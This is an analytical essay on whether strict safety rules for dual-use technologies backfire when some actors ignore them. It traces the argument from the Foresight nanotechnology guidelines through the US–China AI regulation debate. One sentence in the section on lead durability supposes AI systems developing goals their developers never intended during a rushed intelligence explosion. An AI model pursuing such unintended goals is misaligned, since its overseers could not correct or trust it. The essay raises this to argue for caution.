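# Strict safety rules and the actors who ignore them: effects on compliance, competitiveness and risk

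## The claim that strict rules favour those who ignore them

Governments, professional bodies and companies write safety rules for dual-use technologies, which have both beneficial civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. These rules rarely cover everyone who could build the technology, and some of the people they cover break them. Critics of strict regulation have long argued that this can make a very strict rule worse than a mild one. They say that actors who obey the strict rule weaken themselves while those who ignore it carry on, so the danger grows.

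The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, stated the whole argument in a few sentences of the June 2000 version of its guidelines on molecular nanotechnology. Jacobstein (2006) restated it, with some important changes in wording, in the sixth draft of these guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*.

Proponents of molecular nanotechnology wanted to build products of any size from the molecule up, under programmed control. They expected it to yield very strong materials, new medicine and cheap goods, but also cheap weapons. The Foresight guidelines came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Its dozen named participants included K. Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea in a 1986 book; the computer scientist Ralph Merkle; the law professor Glenn Reynolds; and Neil Jacobstein, who led the later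 revisions. The participants wanted the technology built, and Jacobstein's *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* describes the workshop's aim as supporting active development while minimising the risks.

The drafters had no record of compliance because atomically precise manufacturing did not exist, so they reasoned by analogy with other technologies. It still does not exist, and *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, found no scientific consensus that it is possible even in principle.

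### Terms

Lawyers use "dual-use" narrowly. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, the European Union's official summary of its export regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) adds a broader sense, in which the harmful use need not be military. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also defines dual-use science broadly and lists nanotechnology among dual-use advances. The broad sense is the relevant one here.

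Many materials laboratories own a scanning electron microscope, which engineers can also use to study the aluminium alloys in centrifuges that enrich uranium. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* (Markussen, 2025) describes how Norwegian police arrested a professor in 2019 for giving four Iranian guest researchers access to such a microscope without an export licence. A district court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison, but a higher court overturned the conviction because the law exempts basic research and knowledge already in the public domain. Norwegian universities went on tightening their controls anyway, a hint that people do not always respond to a strict rule by ignoring it.

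Stringency is how much a rule demands of those it covers. Enforcement is how well anyone makes them comply. The two can move in opposite directions, as Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, illustrates with American law on workplace toxins. The law required such severe limits that the responsible agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, had controlled only ten of the many toxic substances found in workplaces, by a count that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published in 1990. (In that case it was the regulator who gave way, and the factories had no rule to ignore.)

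Actors who do not comply with a rule are either violators or outsiders. A violator breaks a rule that binds it, openly or in secret. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but ran a secret bioweapons programme. An outsider is not bound by the rule, because it never joined or lies outside the jurisdiction. China is an outsider to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states control their exports of dual-use goods. Where the difference does not matter, "non-compliant actor" covers both.

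### Three claims in one passage

In 2000 the workshop's participants were weighing a specific proposal, which was to add molecular nanotechnology to the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They feared that this would put only "the U.S. and other rule following nations" at an economic and military disadvantage. They added that guidelines which people view as too restrictive "will simply be ignored, paradoxically increasing risk". By 2006 Jacobstein had widened the target from weapons treaties to any overly restrictive treaty or regulatory regime, and had dropped the mention of the United States. Both versions run three claims together:

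1. Compliance: actors ignore rules that they see as too strict.
2. Competitiveness: nations that follow such rules lose ground, economically and militarily.
3. Risk: total danger therefore rises.

The compliance claim applies only above some threshold of strictness, because the drafters wrote in the same sentence that they expected most nations to keep to reasonable restrictions. They did not say where that threshold lies. If "too restrictive" just means "so restrictive that people ignore it", the claim is true by definition and useless to a regulator. To test it, a researcher would need to measure stringency independently of how people respond, then check whether the compliance rate (the share of covered actors that obey) falls as stringency rises. That test would still measure only violations by covered actors. An outsider, whom the rule does not cover, can ignore a mild rule as easily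 as a harsh one, although a mild rule might persuade it to join.

The competitiveness claim applies only if some actors obey the rule. The compliance claim, taken to its extreme, therefore undermines it, because if every nation ignores the rule, none falls behind by following it. The concern is strongest when some serious competitors obey and others do not. How much the obedient lose then depends on the safety-performance tradeoff, the extent to which effort spent on safety slows or weakens what an actor can build.

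That tradeoff is separate from how strict a rule is, because even a total ban can be easy to obey if it covers something that legitimate users do not want. For example, the guidelines flatly prohibit artificial replicators (machines that build copies of themselves) capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. But Jacobstein also held that molecular manufacturing needs no autonomous replicators, in development or in use, so a developer who obeys gives up very little.

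The claim about risk, introduced by "therefore", does not follow from the other two claims. If most laboratories obey a strict rule and stop having accidents, while a few ignore it and pull ahead, whether the world is safer depends on how bad the accidents would have been and on what the few do with their lead. The drafters did warn that rules restrictive enough to "drive" research "underground" would leave compliant countries facing danger with weaker technical, economic and military capabilities. In 2006, Jacobstein emphasised defence. He wanted responsible developers to build monitoring systems and countermeasures against hostile devices, and a developer who has stopped work on the technology is badly placed to do that. This is a coherent account of how obedience could make things worse, but it includes no numbers.

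### The 99.99% ban

In their best-known illustration, the drafters wrote that a 100% effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of the technology, but that a 99.99% effective ban would lead to development and deployment by the 0.01% who evaded it. The Foresight Institute's 2004 version says that the less effective ban "could", rather than "would", have this result, and Jacobstein kept "could" in 2006.

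The softer verb is right because the example assumes that the remaining 0.01% can build the technology alone. The percentage is not defined and could refer to people, laboratories or research effort. If it refers to effort, and we suppose for illustration that the whole field would need ten years and that progress is proportional to effort, then 0.01% of the field would need 100,000 years. The example is frightening only if the evaders are unusual, such as a rich state or a group that takes up the work after published research has solved most of the problem.

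That assumption is much more plausible for some technologies than for others. Righetti and Boulanin observe that only a small number of resourceful actors, such as states, can produce nuclear or biological weapons, whereas any motivated individual or group can assemble a mobile weapon from open-source designs and shop-bought parts. Ukrainian drone makers, for instance, use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, in their kamikaze drones. The assumption behind the 99.99% ban is therefore close to true for drones, but it holds for nuclear weapons only if the 0.01% includes a capable government.

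The experts GiveWell interviewed about molecular nanotechnology disagreed about secret projects. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought that a secret government project might succeed in as little as ten years, and that outsiders might not notice because it would not need to hire the best-known physicists and chemists. Adam Marblestone, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected gaps in chemical shipments, funding and researchers' time to reveal such a project. He also thought that secrecy would slow it down, because early progress in a field depends on lucky discoveries that a central plan might stifle. Drexler considered a secret project implausible in the climate of the time.

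The laboratory record since then mostly supports the doubters. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed nine two-carbon units, eighteen atoms in all, in an X on a silicon surface at four degrees above absolute zero. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed about ten silicon atoms one after another. By comparison, Drexler's 1992 design for a molecular factory calls for more than a million operations per second from each device. Twenty-seven years after the Monterey workshop, a company team (the companion paper has 58 authors, including Merkle) is taking first steps, building on more than three decades of other people's work with scanning microscopes. However, this is a single company, so a very small share of the world's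 nanotechnologists can evidently reach the front of this field, at least while everyone else keeps publishing.

A second problem with the example is that it compares a 99.99% ban with a perfect one, which makes the near-perfect ban look like a failure. No government can choose a perfect ban, so the realistic alternative is a weaker rule or none. Under a weaker rule, the same evaders can still build the technology, and so can many others. The ban can leave others without the means to counter the evaders, which raises risk, but it also reduces the number of other developers who could make mistakes, which lowers risk. The example leaves out the second effect.

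### The precedents

The drafters cited history on both sides. Jacobstein argued against strict rules in 2006 by pointing to the biological weapons treaty, which he described as "violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". The 2000 version suggests that moral repugnance may have held back the development and use of the same weapons, even though they are relatively easy to make. If that is right, a moral norm restrained many states even though at least one violated the treaty.

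As a counterexample, Jacobstein conceded that international cooperation has been partly effective in limiting nuclear weapons, but he noted that their raw materials were scarce, whereas mature nanotechnology could run on carbon, which is everywhere. Reynolds adds that a nuclear programme needs a large, conspicuous plant and, until recently, needed specialised equipment, so export controls have identifiable targets. Even so, the controls did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

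The drafters' favourite precedent was the guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from different organisms. American biologists had accepted the guidelines so widely that privately funded laboratories voluntarily submitted their work for review. Reynolds calls this regime the most successful case of technology control in the twentieth century and attributes its success largely to professional culture.

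These cases give little support to a claim about strictness. The biological weapons treaty was a total ban, but it had no inspection system, so it may have failed for lack of enforcement. Nuclear controls were also strict but worked better, helped by the scarcity of the materials. The DNA guidelines covered researchers who had little reason to want a dangerous result. The three cases differ in too many ways to show the effect of strictness alone, and Jacobstein did not claim otherwise. He acknowledged "reasonable arguments on both sides of the treaty question" in his draft, and the group endorsed no treaty.

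### What the drafters recommended

They still supported regulation, but wanted the least restrictive legal environment that would keep development safe and secure, with clear mandates for regulators and as much self-regulation as possible. Reynolds sums up the philosophy as "first, do no harm", meaning that regulators should move in small steps and learn from experience.

The drafters took a harder line on enforcement than on how strict the rules should be. They suggested that future versions of the guidelines might rely on laboratory certification, insurance requirements, randomised inspections and stiff penalties. They accepted that inspectors would miss some violations, and relied on unpredictable visits combined with "predictable and swift consequences for violations". Deterrence here depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty that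 follows, so unpredictable inspections can deter a laboratory without being frequent. The 2004 version also made access to advanced forms of the technology conditional on allowing third-party inspections.

In 2000 the drafters proposed that governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow responsible principles should lose access, "if possible", to intellectual property, technology and markets. The 2004 version adds research funding, designs, software and hardware to the list, and mentions a "substantial competitive disadvantage". The proposal is meant to give the advantage to those who follow the rules, the reverse of what the competitiveness claim predicts.

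The argument about exclusion also fits poorly with the example of the 99.99% ban. Exclusion hurts a refuser who needs what the rule-followers have, but the refuser in that example needs nothing from anyone. A large state with its own scientists and suppliers is much less vulnerable to exclusion than a small laboratory that buys its instruments and reads other people's papers. Such a state is also the actor most likely to finish developing the technology in defiance of a ban.

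## The case for keeping safety rules light

K. Eric Drexler, who helped draft the Foresight guidelines, made much of the same argument fourteen years earlier in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected great power to go to whoever first had artificial intelligence or the assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost anything, including copies of itself. He took seriously the case for stopping both technologies and worked through the ways of doing it.

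A scientist who refuses to do the research changes little, because others will do it. Laws against it have force only in countries where the public can influence the government, so Drexler wrote that a protest movement could at most "open the way for a more repressive state" to take the lead. He found a worldwide ban more promising but thought it almost impossible to negotiate or enforce. Imposing one by force would mean conquering countries with nuclear weapons.

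He compared a national ban on this research to unilateral disarmament, and thought the ban more dangerous than giving up nuclear weapons. He reasoned that a country without nuclear weapons can still resist an invader, because those weapons can destroy an army but cannot occupy territory or rule people, whereas assemblers and AI could do both. As in the example of the 99.99% ban, he warned that "without a total success, a major success would mean disaster for the democracies."

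Drexler feared that an all-out race by the democracies would alarm the Soviet Union, perhaps into attacking while it still could. He wanted instead a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", and planned to use it to put strict controls in place. Researchers would confine freely programmable assemblers to sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, which would incinerate their contents if anyone tried to open them. Everyone else would get limited assemblers, which could make only approved products. New designs would need a public safety review before release. Research would be almost unrestricted, and the strict rules would apply to what left the laboratory.

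### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed in *Wired* magazine that humanity "relinquish" the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, an approach Drexler had rejected. Joy argued that self-replicating products of any of the three could spread out of control. Drexler had hoped to defend against such replicators with "active shields", swarms of nanomachines that would work like an immune system. Joy thought these shields might attack the biosphere, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. As a precedent for relinquishment, he cited the United States, which had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. He admitted that policing commercial research would require verification on an unprecedented scale.

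The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alarm Joy and agreed with much of his diagnosis, but in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to the breadth of the remedy. He argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because many industries arrive at it separately as they make things smaller. Abandoning such broad fields would, in his view, forfeit treatments for cancer, and relinquishing technological advance would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also expected it to push the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. The philosopher Max More was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, calling Joy's policy unworkable and "ethically appalling" and arguing that it would bring authoritarian control and still fail.

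Kurzweil's warning about underground work is in tension with his argument that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. To support that argument, he quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose conclusions he rejected. Kaczynski argued there that medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing, and on a rich economy to supply the equipment. If that is true of medicine, it is presumably true of self-replicating machines, and a terrorist cell cut off from the rest of science would make little progress. Like the 99.99% ban, the warning is more convincing for a large state, which is the case that worried Drexler.

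Kurzweil also accepted a good deal of control. He endorsed the Foresight rule against machines that can replicate in the wild, and a design by Ralph Merkle in which replicators must fetch their instructions from a secure central server instead of storing them. He also accepted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance. He disagreed with Joy about the "granularity" of relinquishment, his term for how finely a rule picks out the dangerous part of a field.

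He later extended his argument to regulation. In a 2003 passage, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*, he listed "highly restrictive regulation" and secret government programmes as things that would help dangerous applications become dominant. This claim is much broader and vaguer than his claim about abandoning whole fields. In a July 2005 lecture, *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, he was still arguing that people cannot simply relinquish technology.

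### Prohibition, military control or modest regulation

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, the most systematic comparison of the options, Glenn Reynolds examined what would happen if the American government banned molecular nanotechnology, restricted it to the military, or allowed civilian work under modest regulation.

He argued that a ban is hard even to write. If it covers only the building of assemblers, nearly all the earlier research stays legal, and only the last steps would be done in secret. If it covers that research too, it would also ban chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology. He also held that a ban "must be both universal and perfect to be any good". In his view, even one that stopped 99.999% of the research would leave a few rogue states with a monopoly and everyone else without countermeasures.

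Reynolds's precedent for military control was the Atomic Energy Act, which made some information secret from the moment anyone discovered it. One small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that its invention included a classified idea for producing fissionable material. The law barred the company's executives from seeing their own invention unless investigators cleared them. Reynolds thought military control was less dangerous than a ban, because a country with a secret programme would be at a disadvantage against a hidden rival but not helpless. But he expected military devices to be less safe than civilian ones, because secrecy would leave fewer people able to find their faults.

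That left modest regulation, which he modeled on the handling of recombinant DNA research. In 1974 leading biologists publicly called for a moratorium on experiments that might produce deadly bacteria or viruses. Scientists generally observed it until 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California drew up guidelines. The National Institutes of Health then applied these to the research it funded, and relaxed them as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated.

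The regime that Reynolds holds up as a model of light regulation began with a complete halt to certain experiments, and the scientists complied, which counts against the view that people ignore strict rules. But the halt was narrow and short, and the scientists had imposed it on themselves. Reynolds allowed that nanotechnology might one day need something similar.

Reynolds also borrowed Cass Sunstein's argument that strict rules can backfire even when everyone obeys them. Strict pollution standards for new cars make those cars more expensive, so people keep their old, dirtier ones for longer. A strict rule on a new technology could likewise prolong the use of a more dangerous old one. The argument applies only where an older technology does the same job less safely, and Reynolds did not name one for nanotechnology.

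### The American argument about AI

Americans who make this case about AI worry more about China than about rule-breakers at home. They also make it against rules far milder than a ban.

Vice President JD Vance argued for light regulation of AI at an international summit in Paris in February 2025. He told the governments there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*). He also said that the United States led in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way" (extract in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*).

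Three months later, Republicans in Congress tried to amend a budget bill to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support because Congress had not yet passed national laws on children's safety and privacy online. The Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. AI Magazine's *Congress drawing the line on AI regulation* (2025) describes the vote as a rare moment of bipartisan opposition.

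The idea was probably less unpopular than the vote suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), itself a critic of the moratorium, blamed the defeat on how supporters had drafted it to fit the budget rules. In November 2025 President Trump asked Congress to pass a ban on state AI rules, either in the annual defence bill or separately. He wrote in a post, quoted in NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*, that if Congress did so, "nobody will ever be able to compete with America".

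This version of the argument does not depend on anyone breaking the law. Trump complained that overregulation by the states threatened American growth. It could do so only if companies obeyed the rules or moved their investment elsewhere.

Proposals to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work, brought the debate closer to the one between Joy and Kurzweil. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a statement against developing superintelligence before there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied on 27 October with an essay, listed under Ground News as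 *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). The essay treats the statement as a repeat of the same group's 2023 call for a moratorium.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argued in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that countries which restrict inquiry fall behind. As an alternative to a ban, he said that auditing high-risk systems and monitoring incidents would deal with the risks.

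In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Castro, by then ITIF's president, responded in its *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does." He argued that a ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. Drexler made much the same argument about a different country in 1986.

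### The argument premise by premise

Together these writers supply an argument with five premises:

1. Some actors will not obey a strict rule.
2. Obeying it slows the others appreciably.
3. Being ahead in the technology matters.
4. The actors who disobey are more dangerous than the ones who obey.
5. Lighter rules would be both obeyed and sufficient.

The first four are meant to show that a strict rule does harm, but without the fifth they do not show that a light rule would do better.

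Drexler and Reynolds argue from the nature of the technology that some actors will not obey strict rules. Drexler observed that biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or economic benefits. Negotiators would have no obvious place to draw the line, and inspectors could never be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough. Reynolds added that nanotechnologists work with computers and with microscopes that they often build themselves, so inspectors have no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to look for.

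ITIF's one-sentence prediction about China is plausible, but China is not subject to American law, so its conduct is not evidence of whether strict rules cause disobedience. The prediction also concerns unilateral restraint. A worldwide ban would raise the questions of whether China would join and whether it would cheat, which ITIF's statement does not cover.

A ban slows whoever obeys it by design, but the argument made by Vance, Trump and the supporters of the moratorium on state laws depends on much milder rules doing so too, and their examples are indirect. Vance cited the European Union's data-protection law, which he said burdens small firms with endless compliance costs and leads some to block European users instead. In testimony to a House hearing on AI regulation, Thierer (2025) said that Europe had "decimated" its digital technology sector with over-regulation, and warned that American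 legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. Most bills never pass, so their number is a poor guide to the burden of law. The effects of a privacy law are also weak evidence of how far a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would slow its developer.

Kurzweil mostly assumes that being ahead matters, while Drexler gives the fullest account of why. Drexler argues that assemblers could turn out weapons so fast that "a lag of a single day could be fatal", and that automated engineers could do a million years of human work on defences in a single year. Reynolds supports the premise with history, noting that steamships, repeating firearms and high explosives gave the Western powers almost unchallenged supremacy in the nineteenth century.

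Castro's position is harder to defend. He calls many of the worst dangers of advanced AI speculative but treats a Chinese lead in it as a serious threat. If AI becomes powerful enough to decide the balance of power between states, its dangers are hard to dismiss as speculative. He could reply that the lead that matters is in AI well short of superintelligence, and that the Sanders bill would, in his view, stop that AI too.

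Even if being ahead matters a great deal, a leader can accept some delay without losing its lead. If it is a year ahead and a safety rule delays it by three months, it is still nine months ahead. Drexler wanted the democracies to use their lead in this way, so his argument is a reason to oppose rules that would use up the whole lead, but it is compatible with strict rules that would leave some of it.

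Drexler also gives the most serious defence of the claim that those who ignore safety rules are more dangerous. He argued that totalitarian states have needed their people as workers, but that a state with assemblers and advanced AI would not, and so might kill them. Kurzweil names terrorists and Reynolds names rogue states, without much further argument. Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. These are all cases of deliberate abuse. A well-meaning laboratory in a hurry could still cause a terrible accident, and Drexler, at least, was as worried about accidents as about tyrants.

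The fifth premise makes two claims, and the one about obedience is stronger. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book by Drexler and his co-authors, published by the Foresight Institute, proposed that a device should become cheap and abundant once it had passed inspection. The public could then have what it wanted "without anyone needing to break safety rules". This is sensible because many people break rules to get something useful, and a rule that gives them a safe version removes that reason, but it does nothing about a person who wants a weapon.

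The evidence that light rules would be sufficient is weaker. Reynolds relies on biotechnology, where the epidemics that early critics feared never happened. Yet he also says that the real problem with nanotechnology is abuse rather than accidents. He says licensing would give incomplete protection against abuse, just as bombers get round controls on explosives by mixing fertiliser with fuel oil. His best evidence is therefore about accidents, which he considers the less serious problem.

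Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence, estimating that the damage they do is worth less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He expected a far stronger response to anything lethal. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, he also held that existing rules on food, drugs and materials were enough for near-term products such as nanoparticles. He pointed out that a bioterrorist does not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator, though a bioterrorist would ignore a light rule just as readily as a strict one.

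Kurzweil relies on antiviral drugs, and Drexler on active shields, to defend against people who ignore all rules. Light rules are then sufficient only if someone builds these defences in time. ITIF says that AI safety research should proceed alongside more capable systems, but the only evidence it offers is that the government and developers already devote substantial resources to such research. Drexler more candidly called his sealed laboratories and limited assemblers delaying tactics, and he expected lasting protection to come only from shields that nobody yet knew how to build.

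## The case for strict rules even when some ignore them

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticizes the American argument for light AI rules. He grants that AI matters to national security and leaves aside whether the rivalry with China should be called an "arms race". He asks whether a country that gives up safety rules for speed becomes any more secure.

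He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring, so a state should put off strict rules until rivals can no longer catch it. Abiri argues that the bet pays only if three assumptions hold:

1. Durable lead: a burst of deregulated speed produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
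2. Low drag: safety rules cost enough time or money to matter in the race. (The label is confusing, because the assumption is that the drag is considerable.)
3. Net security benefit: reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri denies all three. Refuting just one would show that deregulation is a bad bet, but showing that a strict rule does any good takes a separate argument about what the rule prevents.

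### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence on the first assumption is Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese model in January 2024 but only 1.7% ahead in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 against $9.3 billion in China.

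He attributes the convergence to how easily AI capabilities spread. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years. About two thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open source, and after Meta's LLaMA model leaked that March, others soon built new models from it. Researchers also change jobs and take their know-how with them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model after spending about $6 million on training, although its total development costs were probably much higher.

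The benchmark figures probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. When two models both answer most of a test's questions correctly, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one is much better at harder work. Arena votes record which answers people like, and that is a poor measure of whether a model can break into a network or plan an experiment.

They are also nearly two years old. In June 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was second in AI and "trailing substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. The American lead has therefore lasted longer than the trend up to February 2025 suggested, but it is still small enough for rivals to erase.

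American officials have favoured light AI rules both when the US lead seemed narrow and when it seemed wide, so the size of the lead is probably not what persuades them. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that DeepSeek's latest model showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Seventeen months later Bessent described a substantial lead, but the host of the Brookings programme observed that the administration was still citing the race as a reason to limit regulation.

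A short lead makes speed worth less, as Abiri says, because a rival soon gains whatever the extra speed achieved. But it also means that a small delay can lose a country first place. If the leader is four months ahead, a rule that delays it by six weeks leaves it in front, while one that delays it by six months puts it two months behind. Drexler wanted the democracies to use part of a comfortable lead for caution, and a four-month lead leaves little time for that.

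Losing first place matters less when leads are short. If a rival can make up a gap of a few months, so can the former leader. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in a 2025 paper that Abiri cites, add that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. A rival that catches up quickly may therefore slow down once it has nobody to copy.

The delay is a serious objection only if a lead of a few months could decide the contest. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how that could happen. AI systems that help to build better AI systems might set off an "intelligence explosion", which could turn a small lead into a decisive one. The paper also reports the doubts of other analysts, some of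 whom think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. An intelligence explosion would make Abiri's figures on past convergence a poor guide. It would also leave developers very little time to notice that a system had goals they never meant to give it, so rushing would be most dangerous in the scenario where speed is most valuable.

### Whether rules slow development

Vance told European governments that their strict digital rules had held back their technology companies. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is behind but, in Abiri's summary, attributes the gap mainly to fragmented and shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, repealing Europe's privacy law might not produce many more technology giants.

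Bradford's argument is about a large gap that built up between two economies over decades. A rule could explain very little of that gap and still delay a particular model by two months, which matters when the lead is short. She also accepts that compliance costs are real, especially for smaller firms. Her main examples, privacy and competition law, are as weak a guide to the cost of testing AI models as Vance's were. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) reports that critics in Europe still say the EU's rules impose costs that discourage innovation.

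Abiri also cites studies of environmental, financial and drug regulation, and a model of AI regulation by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime (2024). In that model, strict regulation becomes the best policy for consumer welfare when foreign competition is strong. The result does not settle how strict regulation affects national security.

He says that the conflict between regulation and innovation is "largely illusory", but he accepts that badly designed rules do harm. He concludes, more carefully, that how a state regulates matters far more than whether it does. That claim is easier to defend, and it leaves open how much a well-designed but very strict rule would slow a developer.

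### China's own rules

China is not bound by American law, but it has binding AI rules of its own, even though advocates of light rules usually present it as the actor that carries on unhindered. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must file their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments and keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values". The government had softened the draft by dropping a licence requirement for every service and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. The measures apply only to services for the public.

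China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and a November 2022 rule required labels on synthetic media. Abiri says further measures followed in February 2024, but the text he cites for them is the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms. A broader rule has required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amendment added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026.

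Other steps have been less binding. In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that the State Council has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023. They also list a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, a 2024 party resolution proposing an "AI security oversight system", and a plan for global governance that Premier Li Qiang announced in 2025.

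Scholars disagree about how burdensome the Chinese rules are. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the 2023 measures "quite heavy-handed", and regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they assessed it. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang considers China's approach lenient and thinks it may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Part of the disagreement may be about timing. According to Abiri, most leading models passed review within weeks once companies knew what paperwork the regulator wanted. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

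Abiri uses Baidu's six-month delay to show that China is no "wild west", but it is also a clear example of the slowdown he plays down. The delay could be longer than the current American lead. In his favour, Chinese developers closed most of the measured gap while these rules were in force. The rules delay a product's release, but a company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one.

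The Chinese rules are a better answer to the claim about competitiveness than to the claim about risk. Assessing political content takes up a company's time, so American firms are not the only ones with a regulatory burden, but it does little to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. The 2023 measures also do not cover a laboratory that builds a powerful system for its own use, because it offers no public service.

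### The story of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh also rejects the premise, which Abiri does not challenge, that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. He and Loke write that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the government mainly aims to spread existing AI through the economy. They describe the race to AGI as one between American companies.

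Transformer, an AI news site, gives more of the evidence, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state effort on the American model would require.

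The same article traces how companies have used the race against particular rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. (Transformer has a position of its own here, since its main funder is a foundation that focuses on catastrophic risks.)

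The lobbying is a reason to check the story, but it doesn't refute it, because a company can profit from a true claim. The evidence about Chinese policy is stronger but disputed. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, agree that China leads in using AI across society but deny that it has played down AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, although their companies have far less money than their American rivals.

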